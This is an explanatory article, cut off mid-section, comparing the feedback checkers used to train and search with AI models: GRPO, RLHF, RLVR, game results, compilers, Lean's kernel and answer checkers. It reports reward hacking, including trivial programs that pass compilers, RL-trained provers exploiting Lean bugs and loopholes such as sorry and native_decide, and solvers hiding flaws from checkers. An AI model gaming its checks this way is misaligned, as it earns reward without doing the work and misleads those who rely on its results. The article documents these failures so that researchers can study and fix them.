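# Feedback signals for training AI and for agent search: cost, delay, coverage and error compared

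## How AI systems use feedback, and four ways to measure it

A feedback signal is a verdict or score on an attempt at a task. Developers use it to train a model or to choose among several attempts. A chess program can learn from games won and lost, a coding model from tests that its programs pass or fail, and a chatbot from people who pick the better of two answers. A checker is the program, person or model that gives the verdict or score. Research papers mostly call it a "verifier".

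Language models first learn by predicting the next word in a huge body of text. They mostly get feedback on their own attempts later, in a stage called post-training. The checkers that give this feedback differ in how much they cost, how long they take, how much of the work they can judge and how often they are wrong. Each of these differences limits how developers can use a checker.

### The loop that training and search share

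Training and search begin the same way. A model receives a task, such as a competition math problem, and makes several complete attempts at it, called "rollouts" in reinforcement learning. The attempts differ because the model picks its words partly at random. A checker then evaluates each attempt.

In training, an algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make attempts like the accepted ones more likely. In search, the weights stay the same, and the system keeps the attempt with the best verdict or builds further attempts on it. Google's AlphaEvolve is a search system. Jason Wei describes it in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* as a very clever form of guess-and-check. His sample problem is to find the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons of unit size.

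Training needs a checker only beforehand, for practice tasks, and the improved model may then do well on tasks that nobody can check. Search needs a checker for the current task. An answer key to a thousand old exam problems is therefore useful for training but doesn't help in a search for the solution to an open problem. For training, developers usually package each practice task with its tools, starting state and checker, and call the package an environment.

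### One training step by hand

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is one method for using verdicts to change a model's weights. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced it. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second model, typically about as large as the one being trained, to estimate how good a result to expect. GRPO does not use this second model and instead compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same problem.

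Suppose a model makes eight attempts at one problem and the checker accepts two. An accepted attempt earns a reward of 1 and a rejected one 0, so the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. For the standard deviation, take the squared distances from the mean: 0.5625 for each accepted attempt and 0.0625 for each rejected one. They add up to 1.5. Dividing by eight gives 0.1875, and the square root of that is 0.433. The advantage of an attempt is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation:

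- accepted: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73
- rejected: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58

The algorithm then raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in the two accepted attempts, with weight 1.73, and lowers the probability of every token in the other six, with weight 0.58. A cap limits how much any one update can gain by changing the probabilities, and a penalty discourages large departures from a reference copy of the model. All tokens in an attempt share one advantage, so a pointless detour in a solution that ends in the right answer is reinforced as much as the decisive idea.

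The size of the push depends on how many of the eight attempts succeed:

| Accepted out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none accepted | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.33 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none rejected |

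A lone success among failures gets an advantage far from zero, as does a lone failure among successes. In the top and bottom rows, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero (implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero). The model then learns nothing from the verdicts, even if the checker was right all eight times, because the problem is too hard or too easy for this particular model. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the all-wrong group as a critical failure mode of the method. In *Lecture 5* of a course on post-training, Lambert lists the usual remedies: test problems beforehand and keep those the model solves roughly 20 to 80% of the time, or drop the uniform groups during training and refill the batch with others.

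Real training runs repeat this step so many times that the cost of each verdict matters. DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). That is 512 verdicts per step, or about 5.3 million in total. Over the run, the model's accuracy on the 2024 problems of AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

### Examples, preferences and programmatic checks

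A model can learn from examples without feedback on its own work. A person writes a good answer, and training makes each of its tokens more probable. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) began this way in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired 40 contractors and trained OpenAI's GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. *DeepSeekMath* describes this kind of training as giving every token of a demonstration a weight of 1, whereas GRPO's weights can be large, small or negative. A demonstration therefore doesn't show which of the model's own habits are mistakes. It also requires somebody who can produce a good answer, and *DeepSeek-R1* argues that imitation limits a model to the level of its human examples. Rejection sampling fine-tuning also trains on examples, but takes them from the model's own attempts. A check of the final answers filters the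 attempts, and the model trains on those that pass as if a person had written them.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's preferences between outputs in place of demonstrations. Researchers first developed it in 2017 on simulated robots and Atari games, and later applied it to summarising text. Ouyang and colleagues extended it to instructions of all kinds. Their contractors ranked the model's outputs for about 33,000 prompts, and the team used the rankings to train a reward model, which predicts which output a rater would prefer. They then used PPO to optimise the language model against those predictions on 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. Raters preferred the outputs of the resulting model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. After people have judged a limited number of comparisons, the reward model can score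 as many attempts as the developer can afford to run, but these scores only predict how a person would judge them.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a programmatic check. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on post-training, introduced the term in November 2024 and applied the method to about 30,000 prompts. Half were mathematics problems, where a program compared the final answer with the key, and half were instructions with constraints that a program could test. A correct response earned 10 points and any other response earned none. RLVR refers only to the source of the reward, so it can be used with different training algorithms. *Tulu 3* used PPO, and DeepSeek-R1 used GRPO in January 2025. DeepSeek-R1 also made RLVR popular, as *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) recounts. By the end of that year, *The State Of LLMs 2025* described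 RLVR and GRPO as having dominated the development of language models.

DeepSeek avoided reward models on reasoning tasks because it had observed that they are prone to reward hacking in long training runs, where the model being trained raises the measured reward without doing what the designer wanted. It still used reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's final training stage. Such mixtures are normal, and Lambert describes the clean line between RLHF and RLVR as a teaching device that rarely holds in practice.

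### Cost, latency, coverage and error

This section defines the measures using a small programming task. The task is to write a function that sorts a list of whole numbers. The checker runs the function on three lists, [3, 1, 2], [9, 7] and an empty list, and accepts it if all three returned lists match the expected ones.

Cost is the money, computing or labour needed to produce one verdict. Running the three tests takes very little computing time. Building the checker is a separate, one-off cost, here the few minutes somebody spent thinking up the lists and writing down the right outputs. The cost of building a test becomes negligible when spread over five million verdicts, whereas an engineer who reads each program charges as much for the last as for the first.

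Latency is the time from a finished attempt to its verdict. The tests take milliseconds. Wei gives a much slower example: anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but finding out whether it benefits a general population would take years. A slow signal can still be cheap. Waiting to see whether a seed germinates takes days or weeks but costs almost nothing.

There are two kinds of coverage. Task coverage is the share of tasks in a field that a checker can judge at all. Tests that compare outputs with expected outputs can judge sorting, tax calculations and date conversion, but they cannot judge the choice of structure for a new program. Requirement coverage is the share of a task's requirements that the checker examines. Someone who orders a sorting function might want it to put small numbers in order, cope with an empty list, keep repeated values, handle numbers of several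 digits, finish quickly on a million entries and be readable to a colleague. The three tests examine two of those six requirements. Two people would rarely calculate the same requirement coverage, because the fraction depends on who lists the requirements.

Two rates measure error. The false positive rate is the share of bad attempts that the checker accepts. A function that drops repeated values passes all three tests because none of the lists contains a repeat. A function that compares numbers as text, and so would put 10 before 9, also passes. The false negative rate is the share of good attempts that the checker rejects. A function that sorts the list in place and returns nothing has arguably done what the task asked, but it fails because the tests check only the returned value.

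Suppose that, of 100 attempts, 40 are right and 60 are wrong. The tests accept 38 of the right ones and 9 of the wrong ones. The false negative rate is then 2/40, or 5%, and the false positive rate is 9/60, or 15%. Measuring these rates requires deciding what "right" means and sorting the attempts with a better checker, such as a much longer test suite or a careful reader. Gupta and Joshi point out that the definition of "right" is a choice: if sound reasoning matters, a correct answer that rests on flawed steps is also a false positive. Gaps in requirement coverage and false positives are therefore closely related. However, one can find the gaps by examining the tests before any model has made an attempt, while the error rates depend on which mistakes a model makes and change when the model does.

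Youden's index, a statistic from 1950 usually written J, compresses the two rates into one number:

J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

In words, it is the share of good attempts that the checker accepts minus the share of bad attempts that it accepts. The sorting tests score 1 − 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.80. On the scale in *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026), a perfect checker scores 1, one that does no better than chance scores 0, and one that accepts a larger share of bad attempts than of good ones scores below 0. A coin toss scores 0, and so does a checker that accepts everything, because its true and false positive rates are both 1.

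J doesn't distinguish between false positives and false negatives, so a checker with 20% false positives and no false negatives has the same J as one with no false positives and 20% false negatives. J also doesn't measure what share of the accepted attempts are wrong, which depends on how often the model succeeds. Among the 100 attempts above, 9 of the 47 accepted programs were wrong, about a fifth. On a harder task where only 40 of 1,000 programs are right, tests with the same error rates would accept 38 right programs and 144 wrong ones, so nearly four in five accepted programs would be wrong.

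### When checking is easier than solving

All of this assumes that checking a solution takes less work than finding one, which is often true. Filling in a sudoku may take many trials, but checking it only means confirming that each of the nine rows, columns and boxes contains the digits 1 to 9 and that the printed digits are unchanged. In a more extreme example from *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024), finding two 1,000-digit prime numbers from their product is practically impossible, while checking a proposed pair takes one multiplication.

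Whether checking a solution is easier than finding one depends on the problem. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and most computer scientists believe that some of them cannot be solved quickly. This does not show that checking is easier in general, because NP includes only problems whose solutions are quick to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, as Wei notes, and checking every factual statement in an essay may take longer than writing it.

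Checking becomes difficult when a claim has to hold for every input. A program that eventually stops can be written in one line, but no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether it stops. The sorting function has a milder version of this problem. It must sort all lists, and there are about 2 × 10^96 lists of ten 32-bit numbers alone, so three tests can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs.

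A checker does not have to settle every case. It can accept only what is plainly right and send the rest back, or require the solver to supply a proof along with the program. This keeps the false positive rate low but raises the false negative rate, which is worthwhile when the solver can produce a clearer version with little extra work.

Checking gets harder when the solver is trying to get something past the checker. Someone who wants to hide a security hole in a program can put all their effort into one spot, while the checker has to examine the whole program. But a flaw is usually quick to confirm once someone points to it, if necessary by carrying out the attack, so a second AI system could hunt for flaws and report them. I see no way to make this guarantee that a program is secure, because confirming and repairing one flaw doesn't show that no others remain.

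That is a weaker assurance than a proof covering every input, though it may be enough where an occasional miss is tolerable. The opponent can also be the training process rather than a person with bad intentions, because training on verdicts favours whatever the checker accepts, including what it accepts by mistake.

Developers can also make checking easier by doing the work once, when they build the checker, which Wei calls front-loading. Marking a competition problem is trivial with an answer key, and a test suite with ample coverage removes the need to read the code. Wei holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how checkable the task is. For the sorting function, a developer could spend an hour adding test lists with repeated, negative and many-digit numbers. These tests would catch both of the faulty programs described above, and each check would still take milliseconds.

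## Game results, compilers and proof checkers

Games, programming languages and formal logic front-load human work more than other sources of feedback do. Once someone has written down the rules, a program can apply them to any number of attempts without example outputs or an answer key. Each check takes little compute and almost always applies the rules correctly. The rules of chess cover nearly everything that matters in a game, but the rules a compiler checks cover very little of what matters in a program.

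### Learning from wins and losses

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a more general version that also learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess). AlphaZero started from random play and was given only the rules.

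For each board position, AlphaZero's neural network outputs a probability for each legal move, p, and an estimate of the final result, v, from −1 (loss) to +1 (win). Before each move in training, the program runs 800 simulated continuations, favouring moves that have a high probability, lead to positions with high values and have not yet been tried often. The program then uses the share of visits each move receives, π, as an improved version of p.

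When the game ends, the rules determine the result z, which is −1, 0 or +1. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce this quantity:

loss = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

Suppose the network rated a position at +0.2 and the player went on to lose. The value error is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44, so training lowers the network's rating of that position and similar ones. Suppose also that the network gave three possible moves probabilities of 50, 30 and 20%, and the search visited them 120, 600 and 80 times. The visit shares are 15, 75 and 10%, and the middle term moves the network's probabilities towards those shares. The last term only keeps the weights small.

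The result z affects move choice only indirectly, since it does not appear in the term that trains move choice. Results correct the values, better values steer the search towards better moves, and the network learns to propose those moves straight away. AlphaGo Zero worked similarly but predicted only wins and losses, because its games had no draws. It also used the best player so far to generate its games, and a newly trained player had to beat that player by a margin of 55% to replace it. AlphaZero dropped this contest and updated a single network continually.

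| Game | Self-play games | Training time | Time to overtake a strong earlier program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | 4 hours (Stockfish) |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | under 2 hours (Elmo) |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | 8 hours (AlphaGo Lee) |

In a 100-game chess match against Stockfish, the fully trained AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. In Go, AlphaZero beat a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40.

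Silver and colleagues used 5,000 specialised chips to generate games, which for chess comes to about 3.7 chip-seconds per game. Nearly all of that computation went into choosing moves. Scoring a finished game adds almost nothing, because the code that generates legal moves also recognises checkmate. Thousands of games can run at once without waiting for a person, because the board exists only in software. A chess move took about 40 milliseconds, so a game of 100 moves, counting both sides, lasted about four seconds.

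However, one result is weak evidence about any single move. If a player gives away the queen and wins because the opponent gives it back, every one of that player's positions gets a +1, including the position just after the blunder. Over millions of games this mostly averages out, because players who lose a queen usually lose. AlphaZero's search helps more directly, because it can return to the same position and try a different move, which gives a separate target for each move. GRPO has no comparable signal for each step, because it assigns a single advantage to a whole attempt.

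Self-play also supplies an opponent of similar strength, because both sides improve together, so neither wins nearly every game. But a win only shows that a player beat that particular opponent, so matches against Stockfish and Elmo were needed as evidence of strength.

The game result identifies the winner with practically no error. The one exception is that Silver and colleagues deliberately stopped chess and shogi games that went on too long and scored them as draws, whatever the position. Coverage is complete within the game, because winning is the whole aim, but does not extend beyond it. The team trained a separate network for each game, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

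### What a compiler guarantees

A compiler translates a program into a form that a computer can run, and rejects it if it breaks the rules of the language. Many compilers include a type checker, which confirms that each operation receives the right kind of data. Here is an attempt at the sorting function from the previous section, written in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs:

```
def sortList (xs : List Nat) : List Nat := []
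```

The part before `:=` declares that the function takes and returns a list of natural numbers. The part after it always returns an empty list, which counts as a list of natural numbers, so the program compiles even though it ignores its input. If it returned the word "done", the compiler would reject it.

This guarantee is narrow, but it holds for every input. The function above never returns text, whatever list it is given. The three tests in the previous section checked the sorted output itself, but only for three lists.

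A compiler would be very easy to exploit as the only reward in training. A model could earn full marks on every sorting task with a one-line program that returns an empty list. Gupta and Joshi cite an earlier survey that presents programmatic rewards as nearly immune to reward hacking, on the grounds that a model cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker. But the empty-list program earns the reward without tricking the compiler, because its types are correct and the compiler doesn't check whether it sorts.

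False negatives, where the checker rejects a correct program, are rarer. A type checker may reject an expression such as `if true then 3 else "three"`, although it would always produce 3. Lean also normally rejects a function unless it can establish that the function eventually stops. A small rewrite often fixes such problems, and the error message usually points to the offending line, which helps an agent repair its program. A compiler is therefore a good first filter, because it avoids spending time on tests for programs that could never run.

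Lean's types can also express much more than "a list of numbers". The sorting function's return type could require a list and a proof that its entries are in ascending order and match those in the input. The empty-list program would then fail to compile. This type would cover four of the six requirements listed earlier, for every possible list, but not speed or readability.

People have started to check real software this way. In the talk *Lean* (2026), Lean's creator Leonardo de Moura described how a general-purpose AI, with no special training in theorem proving, translated the compression library zlib into Lean. The translated code passed the library's test suite, and the AI then proved it correct for every possible input.

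### How Lean's kernel accepts a proof

Lean treats a mathematical statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type, so checking a proof is a form of type checking. A very small theorem shows how this works:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The theorem states that if p and q are both true, then q and p are both true. The assumption `h` is a proof of "p and q" with two parts, where `h.1` proves p and `h.2` proves q. A proof of "q and p" needs the same parts in the opposite order. Lean's kernel, the small program that makes the final check of every proof, confirms that the type of `h.2` matches q and the type of `h.1` matches p, then accepts the proof. If the parts were in the wrong order, the kernel would reject the proof because it would find a proof of p where it needs a proof of q.

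Longer proofs work the same way, with many more steps. The kernel examines only the finished proof, so a model may find it by guessing or by calling automated search procedures. Lean can also list the axioms a theorem depends on. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three standard axioms, and any gap marked with the placeholder `sorry` also appears in the list.

De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports that a new Lean kernel checks all 2.5 million lines of Mathlib, the main community library, in about 100 seconds on eight threads. Most of the delay comes earlier, when Lean turns the text that people or models write into the objects that the kernel reads. Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem takes 5 hours and 52 minutes to build from scratch on 96 processor cores. This is 563 core-hours, or about 69 core-seconds for each of its 29,511 theorems.

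### Training on the kernel's verdict

A developer can train a model with an algorithm such as GRPO by giving it formal statements to prove and using Lean's pass-or-fail result directly as the reward. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover are language models trained with reinforcement learning to write Lean proofs. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof is closer to AlphaZero. A network proposes proof steps, a search explores combinations of them, and a proof that Lean accepts counts as a win.

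The training data consists of statements, and nobody has to know how to prove them. This is a large advantage over an answer key, because the checker that gives rewards on practice problems can also verify a proof of an open conjecture. But when the kernel rejects a proof, that doesn't show whether the statement is false or the attempt was poor. A model could use its whole budget on a statement that has no proof.

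Training can also reward a model for exploiting faults in the software around the kernel. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug in Lean versions before 4.20.0 that let a search command called `apply?` report success although no theorem had passed the ordinary kernel check. At least three published proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on it. Benchmark files that use `sorry` to leave a proof blank create another loophole, because Lean then lets a model "prove" the unproved statement by citing it. The command `native_decide` creates a third, because it depends on Lean's whole compiler being correct, and known compiler bugs have allowed proofs of false statements.

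Ammanamanchi and colleagues conclude that provers trained with reinforcement learning will exploit any loophole that raises the reward. Joachim Breitner, who develops Lean, is less worried about agents at work. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), he reports that he had not yet seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody had asked it to. Both can be right, because an agent with a proof to write may have no reason to look for bugs, but if a single attempt during training stumbles on a loophole, the algorithm makes that behaviour more likely.

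### Errors in the kernel

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean accepted the invalid proof because its kernel failed to check one part of certain complicated type definitions, according to de Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short derivation of a contradiction, and the developers had a fix within an hour of his report. Lean's release notes (2026) explain that, before the fix, a malicious program could have made the kernel accept any theorem.

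The fake disproof also passed nanoda, a second kernel that Chris Bailey wrote independently in another programming language. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, takes this as a reason to doubt the value of second checkers, and knows of no case in which one caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. De Moura draws the opposite lesson, because the disproof depended on two unrelated bugs, one in each kernel. Nanoda's developers had fixed theirs a week before the report, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the disproof. This argument for second checkers is reasonable, though it rests on an incident in which the outdated second checker failed.

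By October, Lean came with four extra kernels. Anthropic's model Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under Breitner's supervision, along with a proof that con-leche never accepts a contradiction. The proof rules out programming mistakes in the kernel, but not in the compiler that translates it, so Breitner also made a version in a different language. When an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, mathematicians used con-leche to check it.

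### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

Misstated theorems are a much bigger problem than kernel bugs. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog Xena, gives a two-line example in Lean. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3. This looks like Fermat's Last Theorem and it compiles, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

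Ammanamanchi and colleagues used programs to look for such mistakes in 13 versions of five widely used collections of Lean problems, about 10,300 problems in all. The programs produced 4,833 findings, most of which are warnings rather than confirmed errors. For example, Lean defines 2 divided by 0 as 0, and 2 − 3 as 0 for natural numbers, so a formula that ignores these cases may not mean what its author intended. For 398 findings, the programs produced a proof of the defect, such as a counterexample. Half of those came from a single version of one collection, where the problem files contained axioms that a solver could simply cite. Many of the 13 versions overlap, so neither the total number of findings nor the number with proofs gives an error rate.

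Errors in a formal statement can make it impossible to prove or too easy to prove. One problem about the whole-number solutions of an equation had two variables swapped in its answer, so the statement to be proved was false. In another collection, a translation mistake made the assumptions contradict each other, so anything could be proved from them, and the proof was trivial. An AI system called Aristotle found an easy proof for Problem 124 from a list of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but only because the Lean version was weaker than the question he had meant to ask. Nobody had noticed this until then.

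Ammanamanchi and colleagues hand-corrected 20 problems with proven defects to measure the effect on scores. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved three of the corrected problems and Kimina-Prover solved two. Neither had solved any of the originals, which were unprovable. Repairing a different collection, whose statements were too weak, lowered scores. In training, every attempt at an unprovable statement would fail, which would give GRPO no training signal. A statement that is too weak does more harm, because it rewards the model for proving something weaker than intended.

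These errors are hard to find automatically because doing so requires knowing what the author meant. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 detected 91% of the mismatches in a test set of 92 problems, but only 24% of its alarms were correct. Gupta and Joshi report 84.5% precision for a pipeline that translates answers into Lean before proving them, so roughly one in six of the answers it accepts is wrong.

Sometimes the Lean code is correct but doesn't prove the paper's main theorem. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. Xena counted about 38 of those 290 in which the code did not state the main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its code proves one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved the main theorem in every paper, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" could easily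 assume it did.

### Proofs with millions of lines

Despite these problems, Lean's checks have supported some very large projects. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. People supplied the one-line statement of the theorem and occasional advice about priorities. Anthropic reports that the agents produced about six billion tokens and proved 30,300 theorems, or roughly 200,000 tokens per theorem.

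An earlier setup had failed because the agents lost track of the project. The successful one used a platform called Prove2Me. DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, describes it as a tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. An agent can prove a theorem by assuming that the statements below it in the tree are true, while other agents work on those. Each agent gets a verdict on its piece long before the whole proof exists. Before an agent tried to prove a statement, other agents usually checked that it was true as written, which saved effort on several false ones.

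Checking the parts of a proof separately does not guarantee that they fit together. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes how the team recompiled all 29,511 theorems in the final proof, built them as one project and confirmed that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. A separate tool compared the final statement with a reference version, and the proof checker nanoda also accepted the proof.

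To trust the result, a person has to understand only the final theorem statement and the definitions it uses, which for Fermat's Last Theorem are elementary. The agents invented many other definitions along the way, some narrower than the usual ones, but an odd definition in the middle of the proof cannot change what the final theorem means.

The classification of finite simple groups is harder to read. This theorem lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, which are mathematical objects that describe symmetry. Its original proof fills about 15,000 pages. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents to produce a 43.1-million-line Lean proof in 24 days. But the final statement depends on around 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the 26 exceptional groups that fit no general family. By mid-November,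 Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the definitions of those groups carefully.

He considers the proof itself the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If a definition described the wrong group, the correct group would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false and have no proof. A definition that was too loose could still go unnoticed, so somebody should read the definitions.

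The project also shows that the kernel is stricter than human reviewers. It exposed 34 noteworthy departures from the published record and many small slips. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, for which Cureton, Ilin and colleagues had to take a different route in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. In November Axiom followed with *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, which translates a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry into 16 million lines of Lean.

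A proof produced quickly can be hard to read, maintain or reuse, and the kernel will still accept it. According to Claude's own assessment, about 40% of the theorem statements in the files of its Fermat proof are exact copies of statements in other files. After one update of Lean and Mathlib, 19% of the files needed individual repairs. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports large-scale formalisation but warns that a rushed effort would probably do lasting damage. Size is also becoming a problem for checking. De Moura writes that the current method for running external kernels does not scale to the largest projects, one of which exceeds 50 million lines.

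### Cost, latency, coverage and error

| | Game result | Compiler or type checker | Lean's kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a verdict | Almost nothing beyond playing the game | A little computing time | Little for one proof; 563 core-hours to build the Fermat proof |
| Cost of building the checker | Programming the rules | None for an existing language | None for the kernel, but somebody must write each statement and any missing definitions |
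| Latency | Until the game ends, a few seconds in chess self-play | Usually seconds | Often seconds; about six hours for the Fermat proof |
| Task coverage | Games with exact rules and a definite end | Any program in the language | Any claim that somebody can state formally |
| Requirement coverage | Complete, if the aim is to win | Form and types, but little of what the program does | Everything in the formal statement and nothing outside it |
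| False positives | None about who won; many about single moves | Very common and easy to exploit | Very rare from kernel bugs; more common from misstatements |
| False negatives | Few, such as winning positions cut off as draws | Some harmless programs | Correct arguments with steps left out, and sound ideas aimed at a misstated problem |

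## Answer keys and test suites

Few tasks have exact rules like chess or a formal statement like a Lean theorem. For a typical mathematics problem, a developer has only the final answer, and for a typical programming task only a set of tests. A program can check an attempt against either, so nobody has to read the work. Answer checkers rarely accept a wrong answer, but they often reject a right one because of its notation. Test suites accept wrong programs and reject correct ones, sometimes on the same task.

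### How an answer checker reads 12/36

Suppose a problem asks for the probability of drawing a red marble from a bag of 36 marbles, 12 of them red. The answer key contains 1/3. A model works through the problem and gives 12/36 as its final answer. The checker then takes three steps:

1. It extracts the final answer. Developers usually instruct the model to put its answer in a box, using a command from the typesetting language LaTeX, and the checker looks for that box. Some checkers look for a phrase such as "the answer is" instead. Here the result is `12/36`.
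2. It normalises the answer and the key, which means removing differences that don't affect the meaning, such as extra spaces, dollar signs or a full stop at the end.
3. It compares the two. A text comparison checks whether the characters match. A numeric comparison converts both to decimals and accepts a small difference. A symbolic comparison subtracts one expression from the other and checks whether the result simplifies to zero.

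A text comparison rejects 12/36 because its characters differ from those of 1/3. The other two methods accept it if the program can read the fraction. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested four checkers on 2,062 unreduced fractions. Math-Verify, a Hugging Face library, accepted all of them in its default setting, which reads LaTeX, and rejected all of them in a setting that reads plain expressions. A text-based checker descended from the one in DeepSeekMath also rejected them all. The fourth checker compares text, then numbers, then algebra, but it failed to parse any of the fractions and gave no verdict.

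A teacher who wants fractions in lowest terms might agree with the two that rejected 12/36. If the developer also wants lowest terms, the problem should include that requirement. Otherwise, the model gets no reward for a problem it has solved.

### Right answers that fail

Xin's full audit covered many other kinds of notation. Xin started from 4,990 reference answers and rewrote them in ways that could not change their meaning, so every rejection was an error. The four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Two of the four were different settings of Math-Verify, which accepted 53.8% and 79.9% and disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs. Two laboratories using the same library could therefore report different accuracies for the same model.

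The top score of 95.2% is a little generous because Xin scored each checker only on the forms it is meant to handle. The top checker, which is text-based, isn't meant to handle unreduced fractions or sets, so rejecting every 12/36 didn't lower its score.

In Math-Verify's default setting, spaces, line breaks and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures. For example, the checker accepted `\frac{1}{2}` but rejected the same fraction with a full stop after it. A few lines of code could fix many of these errors, whereas fixing a checker that compares complicated algebra incorrectly might take months.

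Models don't produce all these variants equally often, so Xin's percentages are not error rates for real training runs. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) come closer in *From Accuracy to Robustness* by using answers that models wrote. They had several models answer 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics collections, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to decide whether each answer matched the key. Two people checked 1,000 of these decisions and nearly always agreed with GPT-4o.

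When three common checkers graded one strong model's answers, at least 99% of the answers each accepted were right. Their false negative rate, the share of right answers they rejected, averaged between 7 and 14%. On the hardest collection, the worst checker rejected 22% of right answers.

Some of the rejected answers would be hard for any fixed set of rules to match. One key used the symbol for the number of ways to choose 4 items from n, and the model wrote out the formula n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24. In a geometry problem, the key was π/4 and the model answered 45°. These are equal as angles, but matching them requires knowing that the question was about an angle, which is a problem for a checker that receives only the answers. Checkers reject right answers much more often outside mathematics. On questions from fields such as physics and finance, recall fell to between 0.35 and 0.58, so the checkers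 rejected roughly half of the right answers. Precision stayed at 0.98 or higher.

Recall also fell as the models improved. Huang and colleagues attribute this to difficult problems that only the stronger models can solve, and whose correct answers the rules often fail to recognise. A checker that worked well for last year's model may therefore reject a larger share of the correct answers from this year's model.

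As with the sorting tests, a checker's precision, the share of accepted attempts that are right, depends on how often the model succeeds, so high precision doesn't guarantee a low false positive rate. A checker with a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.88 accepts fewer than 1% of wrong attempts if half of all attempts are right, but about 8% of them if 90% of all attempts are right.

Gupta and Joshi report that one rule-based checker had a false negative rate of 10.4% and no false positives on MATH-500, a set of competition math problems. This gives a Youden's index of about 0.90. They also cite an audit of 226,000 rejected responses, of which 38.5% were correct. That figure is a share of rejected answers, while the false negative rate is a share of correct answers, so the first can be much higher even for the same checker. For example, if a model gets 900 of 1,000 problems right and the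 checker rejects 10% of the correct answers and all 100 wrong ones, 90 of the 190 rejected answers are correct, or 47%.

These errors also tend to occur together. Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 between the checking failures of eight attempts at the same problem, though this may partly reflect how hard the problem is. A model that writes 12/36 once will probably write it again. If the checker wrongly rejects all eight attempts, GRPO provides no training signal from a problem the model can solve every time. A second checker, run only on rejected answers, can recover many of the correct ones.

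### Wrong answers that pass

The best-documented false positive in Xin's audit comes from a numeric tolerance. The checker that tries text, numbers and algebra accepts an answer if it differs from the key by at most one part in 10,000:

|answer − key| / |key| ≤ 0.0001

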